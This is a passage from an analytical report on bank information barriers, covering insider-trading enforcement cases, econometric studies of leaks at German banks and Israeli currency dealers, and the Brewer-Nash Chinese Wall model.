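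The case against the traders mostly failed. In February 1987 federal agents arrested Freeman and two men from Kidder, Richard Wigton and Timothy Tabor, and prosecutors accused them of trading on secrets about dozens of takeovers. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that prosecutors dropped the charges in May for lack of evidence and admitted they had acted too hastily. In August 1989 prosecutors stopped pursuing Wigton and Tabor, and Freeman agreed to plead guilty to one count of mail fraud.

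That count rested on one telephone call in January 1986 about the buyout of the food company Beatrice by the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR). Freeman said in a court document, which the Los Angeles Times (1989) described, that he had already begun selling Beatrice because he suspected trouble. Then a broker, Bernard "Bunny" Lasker, told him of a rumour that the deal had hit a snag. Freeman called Siegel, who was KKR's banker, and sold more Beatrice after they spoke. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Wall Street Changing Its Ways?* quotes Freeman's account of the call, in which Siegel asked who had told him and then said, "Your Bunny has a good nose."

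Goldman supported Freeman throughout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wall Streeter to Admit Guilt in Mail Fraud*. In 1993 Freeman gave up $1.1 million, the loss he had avoided, and accepted a three-year ban from the industry, according to the paper's *Freeman Agrees to $1.1-Million Fine, Suspension in Beatrice Deal*.

The one leak that Freeman admitted never crossed Goldman's barrier, because it came from Siegel, a banker at another firm. It would also have been very hard to find in a record, since Siegel's remark named no company or deal. A keyword search of recorded calls would almost certainly have missed it.

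Reporters found other signs in 1987 that firms did not enforce their barriers. New recruits in the merger departments of two firms told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had ever told them whether they could talk to arbitrage traders. At a third firm, a merger specialist said his team would call the arbitrage desk to ask why a client's shares were moving, but the firm's lawyer insisted that merger specialists could not communicate with any trader.

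The Morgan Stanley case of January 2024 involved far more money. The SEC (2024) charged the bank and Pawan Passi, the former head of its equity syndicate desk, with fraud over *block trades*, in which a shareholder sells a large holding to a bank and the bank resells it. The bank's main risk is that the price falls before it can resell the shares. According to FX News Group's *Morgan Stanley agrees to pay more than $249M to settle SEC charges*, Passi's desk reduced this risk by telling certain investors about coming blocks on the understanding that they would sell the shares short. If Morgan Stanley then bought the block, those investors took part of it to cover their short positions.

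Suppose a shareholder wants to sell 5 million shares at $40. Investors who know this sell 1 million shares short, and the price falls to $39. The bank buys the block at $39, so the seller receives $5 million less than at $40. The bank already has buyers for 1 million of the shares, because the short sellers need them to close their positions.

The SEC found that Morgan Stanley made more than $138 million this way on 28 transactions. It also found that the firm had failed to stop news of some blocks from passing from the syndicate desk, on the private side, to a trading division on the public side. As a result, the firm could not properly scrutinise that division's trades, according to Global Trading's *Morgan Stanley hit with $249m block trade fraud fine*.

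According to A-Team Insight, Morgan Stanley gave up about $138 million and paid about $28 million in interest and an $83 million penalty. Finextra's *SEC charges Morgan Stanley and former exec with fraud* reports that the bank admitted making false statements about block trades between 2018 and August 2021, and that it said it had since introduced clearer policies.

A merger banker usually has little reason to leak information when only the traders would profit. At Morgan Stanley, the desk that held the confidential information also gained from disclosing it, and a barrier between departments does not remove that incentive.

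### The Citigroup trial

In 2005 the transport company Toll hired Citigroup's Australian arm to advise on a takeover of its rival Patrick. On the last trading day before the bid, a Citigroup trader bought more than a million Patrick shares with the bank's money. ASIC, the Australian regulator, sued. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Citigroup Global Markets Australia Pty Limited* (2007) describes a barrier under strain in unusual detail, because the bank fought the case and its staff testified.

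Citigroup had promised Toll not to use its confidential information for anything but the work. Private-side staff had to clear any sensitive conversation with the public side through the legal or compliance department first. This is what happened on Friday, August 19, and the following Monday:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, 10:14 a.m. to 3:19 p.m. | The trader buys 1,167,352 Patrick shares at A$5.90 to A$6.10, and sells 25,000 to test demand |
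| Shortly after 3 p.m. | The head of equities, who has heard about the buying from a private-side colleague, asks the trader's manager who is responsible and says "we may have a problem" |
| About 3:30 p.m. | The manager invites the trader outside for a cigarette and tells him not to buy any more |
| 3:37 to about 4:05 p.m. | The trader sells 192,352 shares at A$6.20 to A$6.45 |
| About 6 or 7 p.m. | Senior executives consider telling Toll, and the colleague who noticed the buying advises them that they need not |
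| Monday, 8:30 a.m. | Toll announces a bid worth A$6.70 a share; Patrick shares open at A$7.15 |

The head of equities was above the wall and knew about the bid. The manager didn't know, but he suspected that the takeover rumours in the press might be true and that Citigroup might be involved. He chose not to ask, because the answer might have stopped him from doing his job. When the head of equities later wanted to call the manager in, the compliance director objected, "Wait, hang on, Paul is public side." They agreed to tell the manager that surveillance had picked up the trades.

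ASIC argued that the warning on the pavement led the trader to suppose that Citigroup was working for Toll, and that his sales afterwards were therefore insider trading. It did not allege that he knew anything when he bought. The trader had told ASIC that he "probably assumed" the instruction had something to do with the rumours. The judge found that he had not made the supposition ASIC alleged, and that he was too junior for his knowledge to count as the bank's.

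The share prices partly support the judge's finding. The shares the trader sold after the warning would have brought at least A$134,000 more at Monday's opening price, so someone who expected a bid would have kept them. But a trader who merely sensed trouble might well have sold some. The 950,000 shares the trader kept had gained about A$1 million by Monday morning.

ASIC also argued that Citigroup itself had traded on inside information, because several of its executives knew about the bid. Citigroup relied on its barrier to answer this claim. Australian law gives a firm a defence if its arrangements "could reasonably be expected" to keep the information from the person who traded. The judge said the law did not require perfection, and he accepted the defence even though the head of equities had apparently broken the bank's own procedure by not clearing his question with compliance.

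ASIC's remaining claims, which concerned conflicts of interest, failed because Citigroup's contract with Toll excluded any fiduciary duty (a duty of loyalty) to Toll. Toll's finance director testified that he would have preferred the bank not to trade, but that knowing about the trades would not have changed his decisions.

The ruling is weaker evidence for Citigroup's barrier than a win at trial suggests. The trader stayed ignorant that afternoon mostly because of the manager's tact. ASIC also called no evidence on industry standards and did not cross-examine the compliance director about whether the arrangements were adequate. The bank's solicitors drafted the director's 83-page statement, and the judge said it would have been more convincing if the director had helped to prepare it.

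The Australian stock exchange's surveillance staff alerted ASIC after noticing that Patrick's price had jumped from A$5.99 to as much as A$6.53 in the last hours of Friday's trading. They had also noticed that Citigroup's well-known transport analyst published nothing that day, although Patrick had warned of lower profits the day before, and they thought his silence might have prompted some of the buying. The judge thought this clue was visible only in hindsight, but control rooms face the same problem whenever they hold back research, because the silence itself can tip off traders.

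ASIC had to pay Citigroup's costs. ASIC's chairman, Tony D'Aloisio, said the case had clarified insider trading law, according to Investor Daily's *Citi let off the hook*.

### A database anyone could open

Virtu Americas, an American broker, executed orders for large institutions and also traded for its own profit. It told customers that it kept the two businesses apart with "information barriers" and "systemic separation between business groups". The SEC sued in September 2023, alleging that the firm had failed to restrict access to a database of customer orders from about January 2018 to April 2019. Virtually all employees, including proprietary traders, could reach it with a widely known generic user name and password, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles SEC Charges Over Customer Information Access Failures*.

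The database held the customer's name, the security, whether the customer had bought or sold, the price and the volume. These were records of completed trades, but they could still be valuable. A pension fund that wants 2 million shares may buy them over several days, and a trader who sees the first 200,000 can buy ahead of the rest.

Virtu said it had volunteered the problem to the SEC during a routine examination. In a press release quoted in Sidley's *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023), the firm described the data as "hypothetically accessible to a broader group of employees than intended". It linked the lapse to moving a newly acquired business into the database, according to a Reuters report carried by Tiger Brokers, *Virtu, a large market maker, to pay $2.5 million SEC fine*.

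Nobody showed that a trader had used the data, but a shared password weakens any evidence that no trader did. When many people use one account, an access log can show that someone opened a customer's records but not who. Investigators would have to identify the person some other way, such as by matching the computer or the time.

The case ended on December 2, 2025. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) records that Virtu Americas agreed to a $2.5 million penalty for inadequate procedures, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims, so no court will decide whether Virtu's promises misled its customers.

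### Procedures that did not fit the business

Goldman Sachs barred its research analysts from discussing unpublished research with traders or clients. From 2006 to 2011 it also held weekly "huddles", in which analysts gave traders their best short-term trading ideas. From January 2007 the analysts called about 180 favoured investment firms with similar ideas. Goldman hoped to earn more commissions in return, much as Merrill Lynch had in the 1960s. The risk was that analysts would hint at a rating change before publishing it.

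The SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman, Sachs & Co* (2012) explains why the rule did not prevent this. Analysts could share "short-term" ideas freely, but no policy defined the term, and some analysts thought it could cover as much as eleven months. The firm also had no policy to stop an analyst from promoting a share after deciding to upgrade it. In April 2008 one analyst drafted a report raising a company's rating to Buy, discussed the company at a huddle, and proposed the upgrade internally within hours. Goldman published the upgrade four business days later. Compliance staff had drafted a policy on huddles in 2007, but the firm never adopted it.

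Between January 2007 and August 2009, Goldman changed a share's rating hundreds of times within five business days of the share being mentioned in a huddle. Chance could explain many of these changes. Suppose the analysts covered 1,000 shares, discussed 100 of them each week and changed each rating once a year on average. If they chose the shares at random, more than 250 rating changes would still have followed a huddle within a week over that period. The SEC's complaint was that Goldman had no process for finding these coincidences and so could not investigate any of them. It did not claim that every one was a leak.

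The records would have made an investigation difficult anyway. When Goldman's own testers looked for the idea sheets from 20 huddles in October 2007, 15 were missing. Staff who reviewed suspicious trades did not know which shares the huddles had discussed, which was the fact they most needed to identify improper trades. Between November 2008 and May 2011 their system produced 740 alerts about trading before research changes, and they closed all but one after a limited review. Most of those trades were probably innocent. A junior analyst had also written in a colleague's 2007 evaluation that some clients knew about rating changes in advance, but nobody questioned the colleague.

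Compliance staff began attending huddles more often in August 2009, after the press reported on the huddles and regulators began investigating. Goldman ended the huddles in 2011. The next year it paid $22 million, half of it to FINRA, without admitting or denying most of the findings.

The investment adviser Marathon had a different gap. It buys the debt of struggling companies and often joins creditors' committees, in which large lenders jointly negotiate how a company will repay them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Marathon Asset Management, L.P.* (2024) concerns a committee Marathon joined in 2020 for an unnamed foreign company. In October, the committee's financial adviser signed a confidentiality agreement and began receiving the company's secrets. Marathon did not sign one until November 5, because signing would have required it to stop trading.

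During those weeks Marathon's analysts received reports from the adviser and discussed strategy with the trader who was buying the company's bonds. Between September and November 5, Marathon bought another €94 million (face value) of the bonds. From October it also sold more than €22 million of credit default swaps on the company, betting against a default.

Marathon's written procedures named creditors' committees as a place where staff might receive MNPI, but did not require anyone to ask how the adviser kept the company's confidential information out of its reports. The adviser had labelled its early reports as based on, among other things, public information, and Marathon had not checked. The firm paid $1.5 million without admitting or denying the findings, and revised its procedures and training.

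A month earlier, the SEC had settled a similar case with Sound Point, which manages and trades securities backed by pools of company loans. NYU's *SEC Order Provides Warning to Fund Managers with Access to CLO-Related MNPI* describes how Sound Point also joined groups of lenders, where it could learn confidential information about loans in those pools. After an incident showed the risk, Sound Point began reviewing some trades in advance but took three years to put the procedure in writing. Mondaq (2024) adds that the firm had no barrier between staff who made lending decisions and staff who traded the securities.

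### Liability without a trade

Virtu, Goldman, Marathon and Sound Point all settled without the SEC having to prove that anyone misused inside information, because inadequate procedures are a violation in themselves. The SEC can call such a violation "willful" even if the firm didn't know it was breaking a rule, since according to the Marathon order the term requires only that the firm knew what it was doing.

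Regulators have good practical reasons to penalize weak procedures without proving misuse. Misuse is hard to prove, and the Freeman investigation lasted more than two years but turned up only one remark on the telephone. An examiner can find a shared password in an afternoon. The firm also controls most of the evidence, so if regulators had to prove misuse, a firm with missing records would be safer than one with complete records. Fines for weak procedures give firms a reason to maintain a barrier even when regulators are unlikely to detect any particular leak, though a $2.5 million fine is small for a large firm.

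Firms object that this punishes them for gaps that did no harm. Virtu made that point with the phrase "hypothetically accessible." The LSTA (2024), the American loan industry's trade body, pointed out that neither Marathon nor Sound Point faced an insider trading charge. Firms may also not know what standard they must meet. WilmerHale's *SEC Enforcement Actions Reflect Expanding Focus on Advisers Policies and Procedures* (2024) observed that policies like Sound Point's had previously been enough to avoid regulatory action.

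Regulators answer that the law is meant to prevent the risk itself. Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said of Goldman that "higher-risk trading and business strategies require higher-order controls". He added that the firm had been on notice because it had paid more than $9 million in 2003 over weak controls on information from outside consultants. FINRA's enforcement chief likewise said in *Goldman, Sachs & Co. Fined $22 Million for Supervisory Failures* that the huddles had created "an environment of heightened risk".

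This reply is convincing for Goldman, which designed a programme around the risk and then did not monitor it. It also holds for Virtu, which had promised customers a separation that its own permissions did not provide. Alston & Bird (2025) concluded from the case that a firm's disclosures must match who can actually open its data. The objection is stronger for Marathon. Its procedures mentioned the danger, and it learned from the SEC's order which further checks it should have made. The SEC's best answer is that Marathon joined several such committees every year and could have foreseen the problem.

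### Why cases give no failure rate

Regulators pursue cases selectively. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (1988) found that the exchanges and other self-regulators had identified thousands of trades that needed analysis but referred only a small percentage to the SEC, which investigated few of those. Cases that emerge tend to have an informer, a conspicuous trade or a paper trail. Missing procedures are easier to prove than a private conversation, so they probably make up a larger share of cases than of actual failures.

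Most cases also end in settlements. The firm and the regulator negotiate the findings, and the firm may pay to avoid a trial even if it could have won. Of the cases here, only Citigroup's went to a full trial, and the regulator lost.

Even an accurate set of cases would not show how often barriers hold, because nobody opens a file on a deal that stayed secret and attracted no suspicion. Suppose banks handle 10,000 secret deals in a decade and regulators prove ten leaks. The same ten cases could come from 20 leaks, of which regulators caught half, or from 1,000, of which they caught 1 percent. Barriers would have failed in 0.2 percent of deals in the first scenario and 10 percent in the second.

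## What trading data show about leaks

Enforcement cases cover only the leaks that somebody noticed. Economists can instead examine every trade in a market to test whether banks trade better when they hold a client's secret. They don't need to find the conversation in which someone leaked the secret, because anyone who profits from it by trading has to buy before good news or sell before bad news.

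A single trade shows little, since a trader who buys Birch the week before Alder's bid may just have been lucky. Over many trades, luck averages out. A desk that guesses the direction of 1,000 surprise announcements should be right about 500 times, and luck alone will seldom produce a count below 469 or above 531. If the desk is right 590 times, it has some advantage other than luck.

That advantage may be innocent. The traders may know the chemical industry well because their bank has specialised in it for decades. They may have read a rumour in the press, or they may buy the same research as the bankers and react to it in the same week. The comparisons Tuch proposed, with other banks and with times when the bank holds no secret, help rule out public news and expertise. Shared research is harder to rule out, but it should sometimes reach the traders before the bankers, leading to trades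 too early for a leak to explain.

### Lending banks in Germany

German banks are still allowed to trade for their own profit, and many German companies have a *Hausbank*, a main lender that knows them well. Banks must by law obtain financial information from a company before lending to it, and loan contracts usually require the company to report important changes afterwards. A company planning a takeover may also go to its bank first for financing.

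In *Know Your Customer* (2023, latest version July 2026), Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber tested whether this information reaches the bank's traders. They joined two databases that the German authorities had never linked for supervision. One, from the financial supervisor BaFin, contains every trade by every bank with a German licence. The other, the central bank's credit register, lists each bank's loans above €1.5 million, or €1 million from 2015.

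The combined data cover 2012 to 2017. They include 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, that 47 banks made for their own books in the shares of 618 listed companies. They also include 39,994 events at these companies, such as results, forecasts and mergers. The researchers counted a bank as having a lending relationship with a company if it was the company's largest lender, or provided at least 25 percent of the company's loans, in the quarter before the event. By this definition, 28 of the 47 banks had at least one relationship.

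They first compared each bank's returns on its borrowers' shares with those on other shares. The borrowers' shares returned about 4.5 to 6.1 percent a year more. Expertise could explain that, so they turned to announcements that even an expert would find hard to predict: early warnings about results, forecasts that a company issues on its own, and unexpected dividend changes. Most of their tests use only surprises that moved the share price by more than 2 percent relative to the market.

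For each bank and event they measured

net purchases = (shares bought − shares sold) / shares outstanding × 10,000

over the two weeks before the announcement. The result is in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, of the company's shares. They then estimated

net purchases = *a* × lender + *b* × lender × good news + event effect + bank-and-industry effect + error.

"Lender" is 1 if the bank has a lending relationship with the company, and "good news" is 1 if the share price rose relative to the market. Both are otherwise 0. The event effect removes anything that influenced all banks before that announcement, including public rumours. The bank-and-industry effect removes each bank's usual trading in that industry. Therefore, *a* is the lender's extra buying before bad news, and *a* + *b* is its extra buying before good news.

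For large surprises, *a* was −0.10 and *b* was 0.31. Lenders sold 0.10 basis points more than other banks before bad news and bought 0.21 basis points more before good news. For a company of average value in the sample (€2.2 billion), 0.21 basis points is about €46,000 of shares. These amounts are small partly because they are averages that include the many cases in which the bank did not trade.

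Lenders traded normally until two weeks before the announcement. The 0.31 gap in their trading between good and bad news then opened, and it reversed almost exactly over the four weeks after the announcement. Lenders had no detectable advantage before surprises that moved the price by less than 2 percent. Expertise should produce the opposite result, because an expert ought to predict small, expected news more easily than news that shocks the market.

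The pattern also appears before merger news, where the gap between good and bad news was 0.16 basis points. It was 0.23 when the borrower was the takeover target and 0.63 when it was the seller.

### How much the advantage is worth

Haselmann and colleagues also counted what they call suspicious trades, in which a bank trades in the right direction in the two weeks before an announcement and the opposite way in the two weeks after. A bank that flipped a coin each time would do this 25 percent of the time. Across all banks and events the figure was 25.7 percent, hardly better than chance. Before large surprises it was 25.8 percent for banks without a lending relationship and 6.2 percentage points higher, or about 32 percent, for those with one.

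Since 6.2 is roughly a fifth of 32, when a lender buys before good news and sells afterwards, the odds are about four to one that it would have done so without the relationship. The pattern is convincing across thousands of trades but would be poor evidence against any particular trader.

To measure total profit, the researchers revalued each bank's positions every day, as banks do internally. They could do this for 33 banks from 2014 to 2017. Banks earned about €400,000 more per quarter on the shares of each company they had a lending relationship with than on the shares of other companies. The average bank with such relationships had 11 of these companies at a time, so its extra profit was about €4.4 million per quarter. On the shares of other companies, banks lost an average of about €66,000 per company per quarter.

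These profits cover all trading in a borrower's shares, so some of them could come from expertise. A stricter comparison, of the same bank and company with and without a lending relationship, gives about €800,000 a quarter, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The trades around surprise announcements are better evidence of a leak, and the profit figures mainly show that the advantage is large enough for a bank to care about.

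### Testing the innocent explanation

A bank builds expertise on a company gradually and keeps it after the loan ends, whereas a leak should stop when the borrower stops reporting to the bank. The researchers therefore compared the same bank's trades in the same company's shares during and outside the lending relationship. During the relationship, the gap between good and bad news was 0.27 basis points. In all other periods it was −0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

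The result is less certain for the period after a relationship ended, when expertise should be most visible. The estimate for that period is 0.03, with a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to 0.3, and the upper end is about as large as the original effect. The advantage probably disappeared, but the data are also consistent with a good part of it remaining.

The second comparison uses new loans, because a bank learns most about a company just before it lends. When a bank had recently made a new loan worth at least a tenth of the company's total borrowing, the gap was about 0.85 basis points, compared with 0.24 in other quarters of the same relationship. With a lower threshold of €2 million, new loans made no clear difference. This is consistent with banks asking more questions before large loans, but it also shows that the result depends on the definition of a new loan.

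One test separates leaks from expertise by looking at events that involve two companies. Suppose the bank lends to Alder but has no relationship with Birch. If Alder's plans reach the bank's traders, they should do well in Birch's shares before Alder bids for Birch, but not before Birch's own results. If they are experts on Birch, they should do well before both. Haselmann and colleagues found that the chance of a suspicious trade in the shares of companies like Birch was about 20 percentage points higher before joint events such as mergers, joint ventures and lawsuits. It was no higher than usual before those companies' other events. The sample of joint events has only 742 observations, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 5 to 35 points.

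A leak is the simpler explanation, but none of the three tests fully rules out an innocent one. A trading desk might follow a company more closely while its bank is lending to it, using only public information, and lose interest when the loan is repaid. Close attention to Alder might help a trader guess that it would bid for Birch. To explain the results, though, that attention would have to make traders good at predicting exactly the announcements that surprised everyone else, including other banks that follow the company closely.

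### Risk management as a channel

Confidential information can cross the wall without a conversation. German rules, which follow the international Basel standards, require a bank to manage its risks centrally. Its risk managers therefore sit above the wall and can see both what the bank has lent and what its traders hold. They also set limits on how much the traders may hold, and traders can learn something from a change in a limit.

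Suppose the trading desk has sold 200,000 Birch shares short at $40 when the risk managers learn of Alder's bid at $55. If they do nothing, the bank will lose $3 million. If they cut the desk's limit instead, the desk has to buy the shares back from investors who don't know about the bid. The bank has then used its client's secret to avoid a loss, even though the trader may never learn why the limit changed.

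Haselmann and colleagues had no data on limits, so they looked at what each bank held 15 days before a large surprise. Before good news, lenders with a short position bought an extra 0.81 basis points of the company's shares. Those that already owned shares bought an extra 0.16, and those with no position bought an extra 0.04. Before bad news, lenders that owned shares sold an extra 0.25 basis points, while the others did nothing unusual. Lenders were mostly closing positions that were about to lose money, as expected if risk managers were intervening.

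The researchers say this does not prove that risk management is the channel, and there are at least two reasons for caution. A trader with a tip from a loan officer would also close a losing position first, and would find that easier to explain than a new bet. Also, banks with no position in a share often don't trade it at all, which pulls their average towards zero whatever they know. The evidence makes the channel plausible, but a bank could test it much better from its own records by checking, for each change to a trading limit, what the person who made it knew about the company and whether the desk traded as a result.

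This channel is awkward for regulators because they created it. They require someone to see the whole bank for the sake of financial stability, but in their rules on inside information they assume that what this person sees won't influence trading. A risk manager who cuts a limit because of a secret bid has influenced the trade, so the bank could lose the European defence described earlier. The same conduct is easier to defend under the American rule on tender offers.

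### Signs of disguise

Haselmann and colleagues checked whether lenders traded their borrowers' shares in ways that would attract less attention, because traders who were only responding to limits would have no reason to hide their trades.

Lenders had an advantage before surprises that moved the price by 2 to 10 percent, but not before larger ones. Almost all the insider trading prosecutions that BaFin described in its annual reports from 2012 to 2017 involved moves above 10 percent. Lenders also tended to build their suspicious positions from many small trades. Making an above-median number of trades raised the chance that a position was suspicious by 10 percentage points more for lenders than for other banks. The result held when the researchers compared the same bank and company before and after lending began or ended, so it does not just reflect the habits of certain banks.

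Other traders seemed to suspect that lenders had private information about their borrowers. When lenders traded their borrowers' shares over the counter, where the two sides deal directly and know each other's identity, they paid about one cent more per share when buying and received about one cent less when selling than they did on an exchange. This difference is more than a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. Lenders also made more of their purchases on exchanges, where trading is anonymous, before major good news.

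None of this establishes intent. Anyone with a large order may split it up to avoid moving the price, and a trader with valuable information has more reason to do so, whether or not the information was leaked. The missing advantage before the largest surprises also has a more favourable explanation. Control rooms may restrict trading most strictly when a secret is most important, so the barrier may work best in those cases. Still, the disguise is hard to explain if traders learn secrets only through their limits, because a trader who knows nothing has no reason to change venues. If both sets of results are right, some traders probably knew more than they could infer from their limits.

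### Dealers and funds in the shekel market

Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about walls between currency dealers and investment funds with the same owner. They used the test outlined earlier, looking for a sudden rise in trading by a dealer's sister funds when the dealer makes an exceptionally large trade. The figures below come from the December 2024 version of their paper.

The Bank of Israel gave the researchers almost every transaction in the Israeli shekel from January 2019 to March 2024, about 20 million trades. The data cover 7,775 funds, most of them independent, and dealers belonging to 46 banking groups. The shekel is suitable for a study of American-style walls because its largest dealers are the same as the dollar's, and every group in the sample also operates in the United States and so comes under the SEC. Israeli regulators don't enforce these walls, so a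 bank had no reason to hide a breach when it reported its trades to the Bank of Israel.

An event is a trade among the largest 0.1 percent that a firm made, and the researchers followed other firms from five trading days before it to five days after. Their method is called *difference-in-differences*. It compares the change in a sister fund's trading with the change at an unrelated fund over the same days:

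effect = (sister fund after − sister fund before) − (unrelated fund after − unrelated fund before).

They measured trading in standard deviations of each firm's daily volume, so large and small funds can be compared. If a sister fund's trading rises by 0.4 and an unrelated fund's by 0.3, the effect is 0.1, and the other 0.3 is probably due to news that reached everyone.

The subtraction does not remove the effect of a source that only the dealer and its sister fund share, such as a research subscription. But such a source would sometimes lead the fund to trade before the dealer, and the researchers found no such early rise. Trades between the two firms cannot explain why their volumes rose together either. In more than five years, dealers and their sister funds traded with each other four times, for a total of $5.51.

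A result of zero would mean little if the method could not detect leaks, so the researchers also tested it on *connected* firms, dealers and funds with different owners that regularly trade with each other. Earlier research had found that such firms share information. The researchers excluded any connected firm that traded with the event firm on the day of the large trade or in the following five days. They also tested sister funds with no wall between them.

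| Firm that makes the large trade | Firm that might react | Rise in trading that day, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Sister fund behind a wall | None detected; a rise above 0.53 is ruled out |
| Dealer | Connected fund | 0.76 |
| Fund | Sister dealer behind a wall | None detected; a rise above 0.08 is ruled out |
| Fund | Connected dealer | 0.18 |
| Fund | Sister fund with no wall, using different dealers | 1.80 |
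| Fund | Sister fund with no wall, using at least one of the same dealers | 3.15 |

Nobody reacted to small and medium-sized trades, which supports the idea that large ones carry information. The walls also held during the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the war that followed the Hamas attack on Israel, when information was especially valuable. *CV Daniel Nathan July 2026* (Nathan, 2026) lists a follow-up on walls and liquidity during crises as work in progress.

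The evidence against a large leak on the day of the trade is good, but it is weaker against smaller or slower leaks. When Lee and colleagues averaged the reaction over the day of the trade and the next five, connected funds traded 0.15 standard deviations more than unrelated ones. The estimate for walled-off sister funds was close to zero, but its margin of error reached about 0.41. Walled-off dealers could have reacted by up to 0.08, compared with 0.05 for connected dealers. Over this longer period, the walled-off firms might have been receiving as much information as the connected firms.

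The researchers take the figure of 1.80 for sister funds as a sign of what dealers and funds would share without a wall, but it probably overstates how much a dealer would tell a fund. One manager often runs several funds and may place the same order for all of them on the same morning. The funds' trading would then increase together, even with no early rise and no secret passing between them.

Sister firms on opposite sides of a wall did react to each other in one subgroup, where both firms did an above-median share of their trading in currency swaps (exchanging two currencies now and reversing the exchange later). Funds' trading rose by 1.95 standard deviations and dealers' by 0.45. With 16 combinations of firms across two tables, one such result could be luck, but two in the same subgroup are harder to dismiss. However, the standard error for the funds, 0.7148, also appears in the corresponding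 place in the other table. It may be a copying mistake, so the result needs another look before anyone draws conclusions from it.

### Older studies

Most earlier research found signs of leaks. Lee and colleagues list nine papers, all using data from 2013 or earlier, and all but one found signs of a breach. The table includes six of the nine and several others that the two main studies mention. The years shown are publication years.

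| Study | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lehar and Randl (2006) | German banks | Signs of breaches |
| Massa and Rehman (2008) | Mutual funds with the same owner as a lending bank | Funds traded profitably in the shares of the bank's borrowers |
| Seyhun (2008) | Securities firms | Signs of breaches |
| Jegadeesh and Tang (2010) | Advisers to takeover targets | Profitable trading before takeovers |
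| Chen and Martin (2011) | Analysts at banks that lend to companies | Signs of breaches |
| Ivashina and Sun (2011) | Institutional investors that join in large loans | Higher returns on the borrowers' shares around major changes to the loans |
| Massoud and colleagues (2011) | Hedge funds that join in large loans | Short sales before the loans or changes to them |
| Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) | Investment banks that advise on deals, and their clients | Little sign of informed trading before takeovers or results |
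| Kondor and Pintér (2022) | Funds with the same owner as a dealer, after the financial crisis | Higher profits when the dealer traded more with well-connected clients |
| Bittner and colleagues (2024) | German banks that lend together | Signs that the banks pass each other information about mergers |

Only some of these results concern information barriers. A hedge fund that joins in a loan is itself given the borrower's information, so its short sales aren't evidence of whether the wall worked in the bank that arranged the loan. The last study concerns information passed between banks, as in the telephone call between Siegel and Freeman, and a barrier inside one bank can't stop that.

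Griffin and colleagues argued that many earlier findings came from poor data. American institutions report their holdings only once a quarter. If a fund owned no Birch shares at the end of September and 50,000 at the end of December, the reports don't show whether it bought them before Alder's bid on November 16 or after it. Using records of individual trades, Griffin and colleagues found little evidence of leaks.

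The German study, by Haselmann and colleagues, also used individual trades, but it found leaks in trades that the banks themselves had labelled as proprietary. Griffin and colleagues had examined trades by the banks' clients and market makers. When Haselmann and colleagues looked at those two kinds separately, they found no significant advantage either. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. The results give some support to firms that let their market makers keep trading during a secret deal, but count against letting proprietary traders do so.

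### Why the two main studies disagree

The two most recent large studies examined different secrets, different traders and different years.

| | German banks | Shekel dealers and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2012 to 2017 | 2019 to 2024 |
| Secret | A borrower's results or plans | What a firm knows when it makes a very large currency trade |
| Who might use it | The bank's own traders | Funds and dealers with the same owner |
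| Sign of a leak | Well-timed trades before news | A sudden rise in trading |
| Leaks it would miss | Leaks to funds or other banks, and secrets that never become news | Small or slow leaks, trades in other markets, and decisions not to trade |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the period may matter. American regulators were still putting the Dodd-Frank Act into effect between 2012 and 2017, so firms may have had weaker walls then. The German data offer a partial test of whether new rules help. A German law required banks with very large trading businesses to move proprietary trading into a separate subsidiary by July 2016. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of leaks before and after the reform. But the law left risk management centralized, and several legal scholars thought it would restrict trading very little. The data also end in 2017, so they cannot show whether German walls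 have improved since.

The type of secret probably matters more. Information about currencies loses its value within days, so a wall between a dealer and a fund has to hold only briefly. Alder's plan stayed secret for ten weeks, while dozens of people knew about it and could have let something slip. A company's secret can also be worth far more. The large surprises in the German study had an average effect of 6.5 percent, and few pieces of news move a major currency that much.

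The bank also gains more from leaks to its own trading desk than from leaks to its funds, because it keeps the desk's profits but earns only fees from a fund, whose profits go mainly to outside investors. Those investors also bear most of a fund's losses, so the bank's risk managers have more reason to step in when the desk is about to lose money than when a fund is. If secrets leak largely through risk limits, we would expect leaks to the trading desk but not to the funds. Both sets of results fit this explanation, though neither group of researchers tested it.

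Finally, each method might well have missed what the other was designed to detect. The German lenders built their positions from many small trades over two weeks. A method that tests for sudden jumps could easily miss such buying, because it might barely change a desk's total volume on any one day, and no single large trade would show which day to examine. The German method depends on company announcements, which a currency does not have.

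The explanations lead to different predictions, so later data could help tell them apart. If stricter enforcement closed the leaks, German banks should have lost their advantage in trading borrowers' shares after 2017. If the type of secret matters most, the advantage should persist, and funds owned by the lending banks should have it too. If risk limits matter most, the banks' own desks should keep the advantage, but those funds should not have it.

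## Formal models of a barrier, and what a log must contain to show that it held

Trading data can suggest that a bank's barrier leaks, but they cannot determine whether a particular secret crossed it. To determine that, an auditor needs an exact definition of a crossing and a log containing the facts the definition depends on. Computer scientists have worked on the definition since the 1980s. The contents of the log matter more now that firms use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which files to read and which messages to send.

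### Brewer and Nash's rules

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) sets out rules for a computer that holds confidential files about many companies. The intended user is an analyst who advises companies and must not advise one while knowing a competitor's secrets.

Each file concerns one company. All the files about a company form its *company dataset*, and the datasets of competing companies form a *conflict-of-interest class*, with one class for banks, for example, and another for oil companies. The computer keeps a table of which users have opened which files.

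Under the read rule, a user may open a file if every file the user has opened before either

- belongs to the same company dataset as the new file, or
- belongs to a different conflict-of-interest class.

A new user may open any file because they have not opened one yet. The write rule is stricter. A user may write to a file only if the read rule would let them open it and they have no access to confidential files in any other company's dataset.

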